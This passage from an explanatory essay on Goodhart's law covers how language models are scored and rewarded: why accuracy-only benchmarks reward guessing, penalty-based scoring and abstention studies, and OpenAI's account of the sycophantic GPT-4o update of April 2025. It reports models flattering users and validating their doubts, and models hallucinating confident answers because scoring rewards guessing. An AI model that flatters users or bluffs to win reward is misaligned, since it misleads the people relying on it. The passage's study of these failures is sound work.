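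*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for such a limit on general-purpose AI systems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper argues that developers can neither specify their intentions perfectly nor train a system to meet a specification perfectly, and cannot know in advance when further optimisation will turn harmful. This is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the limit hard to set. Without knowing where the harm begins, developers may set the limit too late to prevent it or so early that they give up most of the benefit.

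The alternative is to adjust the proxy as the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivities raises true utility if the system takes small enough steps and people update the proxy in time. On the website, people would have to add diversity and well-being to the proxy once all four attributes reached 5. The proof assumes that the system never sacrifices an omitted attribute without putting the freed resources into the proxy. Without that assumption, a system could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. People would also have to know the sensitivity of every attribute, and Neth doubts that anyone who could measure all this would need a proxy.

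Neth considers a less demanding rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they would have to watch outcomes outside the metric to find out. Some harms take years to appear, and an outcome can get worse for reasons unrelated to the system. An organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

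Averages can also hide the harm. In 2022, the insurer Humana's denial rate for nursing and rehabilitation care was more than 16 times its overall denial rate, so the overall rate gave little sign of the problem. The Senate staff recommended that regulators collect denial rates for each type of service.

Companies can also learn to manage the outcome that others monitor. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. An email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company might correct only the denials likely to be appealed. The appeal figures would then improve without helping patients who never appeal. To avoid this, a regulator could follow up a random sample of patients with denied requests, whether or not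 they appealed, and compare their health some months later with that of similar patients who received the care.

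## Scores and rewards for language models

A language model can answer a question in countless ways, so its developer can't list the one right output for each input. Something still has to count as right, both in training, where good answers earn a reward, and in testing, where they earn a score. Developers mostly use these kinds of ground truth:

| Ground truth | How it works | How it tends to err |
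|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | A grader compares the model's answer with a stored one | Covers only questions with an agreed answer |
| Tests that code must pass | A program runs the model's code and checks the results | Misses faults that no test covers |
| Human preferences | People choose the better of two answers | Can favour answers that agree with the reader |
| User ratings | Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Can favour agreement, and record only how an answer seemed at the time |
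| Grades from other models | A second model marks the answer, often against a rubric | Can accept a confident bluff or favour related models |

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* attributes it to training on human feedback.

Many tests combine two of these sources. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions with reference answers, on which each response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often use another model to compare the responses with the reference answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) used three graders, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 answers. The few disputed grades were not random. In one run, some answers had votes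 from only two graders, and when those two disagreed, the primary grader's vote counted. Adding the missing votes later reversed all 12 of those decisions, ten of them in favour of the same company's product.

### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's simplified theory implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

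Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain. A developer who chooses models by their scores will therefore choose the one that always guesses.

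OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real example from SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so the example also shows a limit of the argument. Kalai and colleagues support their claim about developers' incentives with reasoning and a review of scoring rules. Nobody has changed a major leaderboard's scoring to see whether developers then build models that hallucinate less.

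### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t).

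It is the earlier threshold rule again, with answering as the action and a wrong answer as the false positive. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. One answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

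| Penalty | Confidence needed | Model that always answers | Model that abstains on 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −35 |

The two models' totals are equal at a penalty of 1/6, so the first model is better only if a wrong answer does less than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. At a penalty of 9, both models do worse than one that abstains on every question and scores zero.

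Some exams for people have worked this way, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Their instructions state how wrong answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues want test questions for language models to state the penalty too. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing whether to guess, and developers are unlikely to agree on which penalty is fair.

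### What models do when told the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. For example, 75% credit is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

All four models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, with smaller gains for the other two. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered far too often and scored below zero.

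The team also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with the check | Score at a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
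| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer judging by accuracy would reject the check for every model, but one judging by the penalised score would adopt it. The check also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different method.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which went up to 100 points. They asked the models to answer or abstain, and to state their confidence. The questions came from a school maths test and two sets of very hard academic questions. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their stated confidence to decide made almost no difference.

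The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, discarding each answer whose stated confidence was too low given the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, the harder of the academic sets, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but do not use it.

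The results on this exam are weak evidence that the information is useful. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. With penalties this high, almost any rule that discards more answers will raise the score. Even with the threshold rule, all ten models scored below zero, so discarding every answer would have scored higher.

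The wording of a scoring rule may matter more than the size of its rewards and penalties. The main prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, it cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52% of questions to 20%, and its right answers from about 45% to 36%.

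Part of this gain can be achieved without the payoffs or the principles. The researchers ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top ones, matching the number it gave under the full prompt. Of these, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% under the full prompt. The full prompt did better than this ranking on the other two models they compared.

Zong and colleagues then tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, without the principles:

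| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 42% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 43% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never worth answering | 29% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect. Even then, the model gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it could have given, although the reward for abstaining was 40 times the reward for a correct answer. The model responded to the reward without calculating which choice was best.

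This may help explain why models adjusted more in the SimpleQA experiment, which offered credit for abstaining, than in Wang and colleagues' study, which used penalties. But Kalai and colleagues saw similar results with penalties in a small additional test, and the two studies used different models and questions.

### Retrieval systems with an unannounced penalty

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. Businesses buy such systems to answer questions from their own files. A study by do Rosario and colleagues compared three commercial systems, and a model without retrieval, on 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, so answering was worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The researchers did not tell the systems about the penalty because they wanted to measure how the products normally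 behave.

The researchers had collected one document per question, but 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. For these questions, they counted any answer as wrong, even a true one, because the system could not have found it in the documents. The last column of the table counts true answers to these questions as correct.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score at a penalty of 4 | Score if true answers count |
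|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| No retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | – | −1.93 | −1.93 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's system had the highest penalised score. All three retrieval systems were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, so they differed mainly in which questions they answered.

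Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's system led at every penalty they tried from 1 to 9, and that Gemini fell from second place to third at 9. Both findings depend on the ground truth they chose for the 18 questions. If true but unsupported answers count as correct, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 (0.938 against 0.929) and stays second at 9. A company that needs every answer to come from its own files should count those answers as wrong, but someone who only wants true answers should not.

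All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though its product did not rank first. The comparison of abstention rates is also uneven, because the OpenAI and Gemini systems received an instruction to decline when the documents held no answer, while CustomGPT.ai's system did not, as the researchers later discovered. The prompt therefore probably doesn't explain CustomGPT.ai's lead in abstaining.

### Objections and adoption

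A count of hallucinations leaves out the right answers a model loses by abstaining. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%. The method gave up about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the reward for a right one.

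No single penalty suits every use, because a wrongly expanded acronym does little harm while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill people. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but say that stating them at least makes the grading fair. They also concede in the 2026 paper that users rarely state a threshold. A model could therefore do well when told the penalty in a test but still guess in ordinary conversations. Testing without stating the penalty, as in the retrieval study, is closer to ordinary use, but the tester then has to decide how bad each error is.

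Penalised scoring also sorts answers too coarsely. A hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalised scoring ignores how a model divides its probability between wrong answers and "I don't know". Suppose two models both give "I don't know" a probability of 60%, but one gives the remaining 40% to the right answer and the other gives it to a wrong one. If the tester scores only the most likely response, both models get zero. Burns proposes a metric that scores the whole distribution, but it requires those probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

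Major benchmarks had apparently not adopted penalised scoring by late 2026. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards or are themselves popular leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether software patches work. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives slight credit, but an honest admission of not knowing may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The review first appeared in September 2025, and its conclusion was unchanged in the version published in April 2026. In September 2026, Şenol still described most question-answering tests as implicitly rewarding models for answering. Comparisons often report even SimpleQA, which records abstentions separately, as a plain accuracy figure, against its creators' intentions.

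### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A training reward can go wrong in a similar way to a test score. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

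OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the frank answer when all the weight is on the primary signal, but switches to the flattering one once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

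Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which include fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and tests of personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, an omitted attribute in the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so they were likely to share its bias towards agreeable answers, much as test and training labels share a bias when both are based on arrests.

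Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

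OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

OpenAI still describes user ratings as often useful, and its announced changes do not include removing them from training. Its account was an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy. Users' ratings may have been the main cause, but the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so a developer needs to test the combined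 model for sycophancy using evidence other than users' approval. For example, the developer could have users assert claims that reference answers show to be false, and count how often the model agrees.
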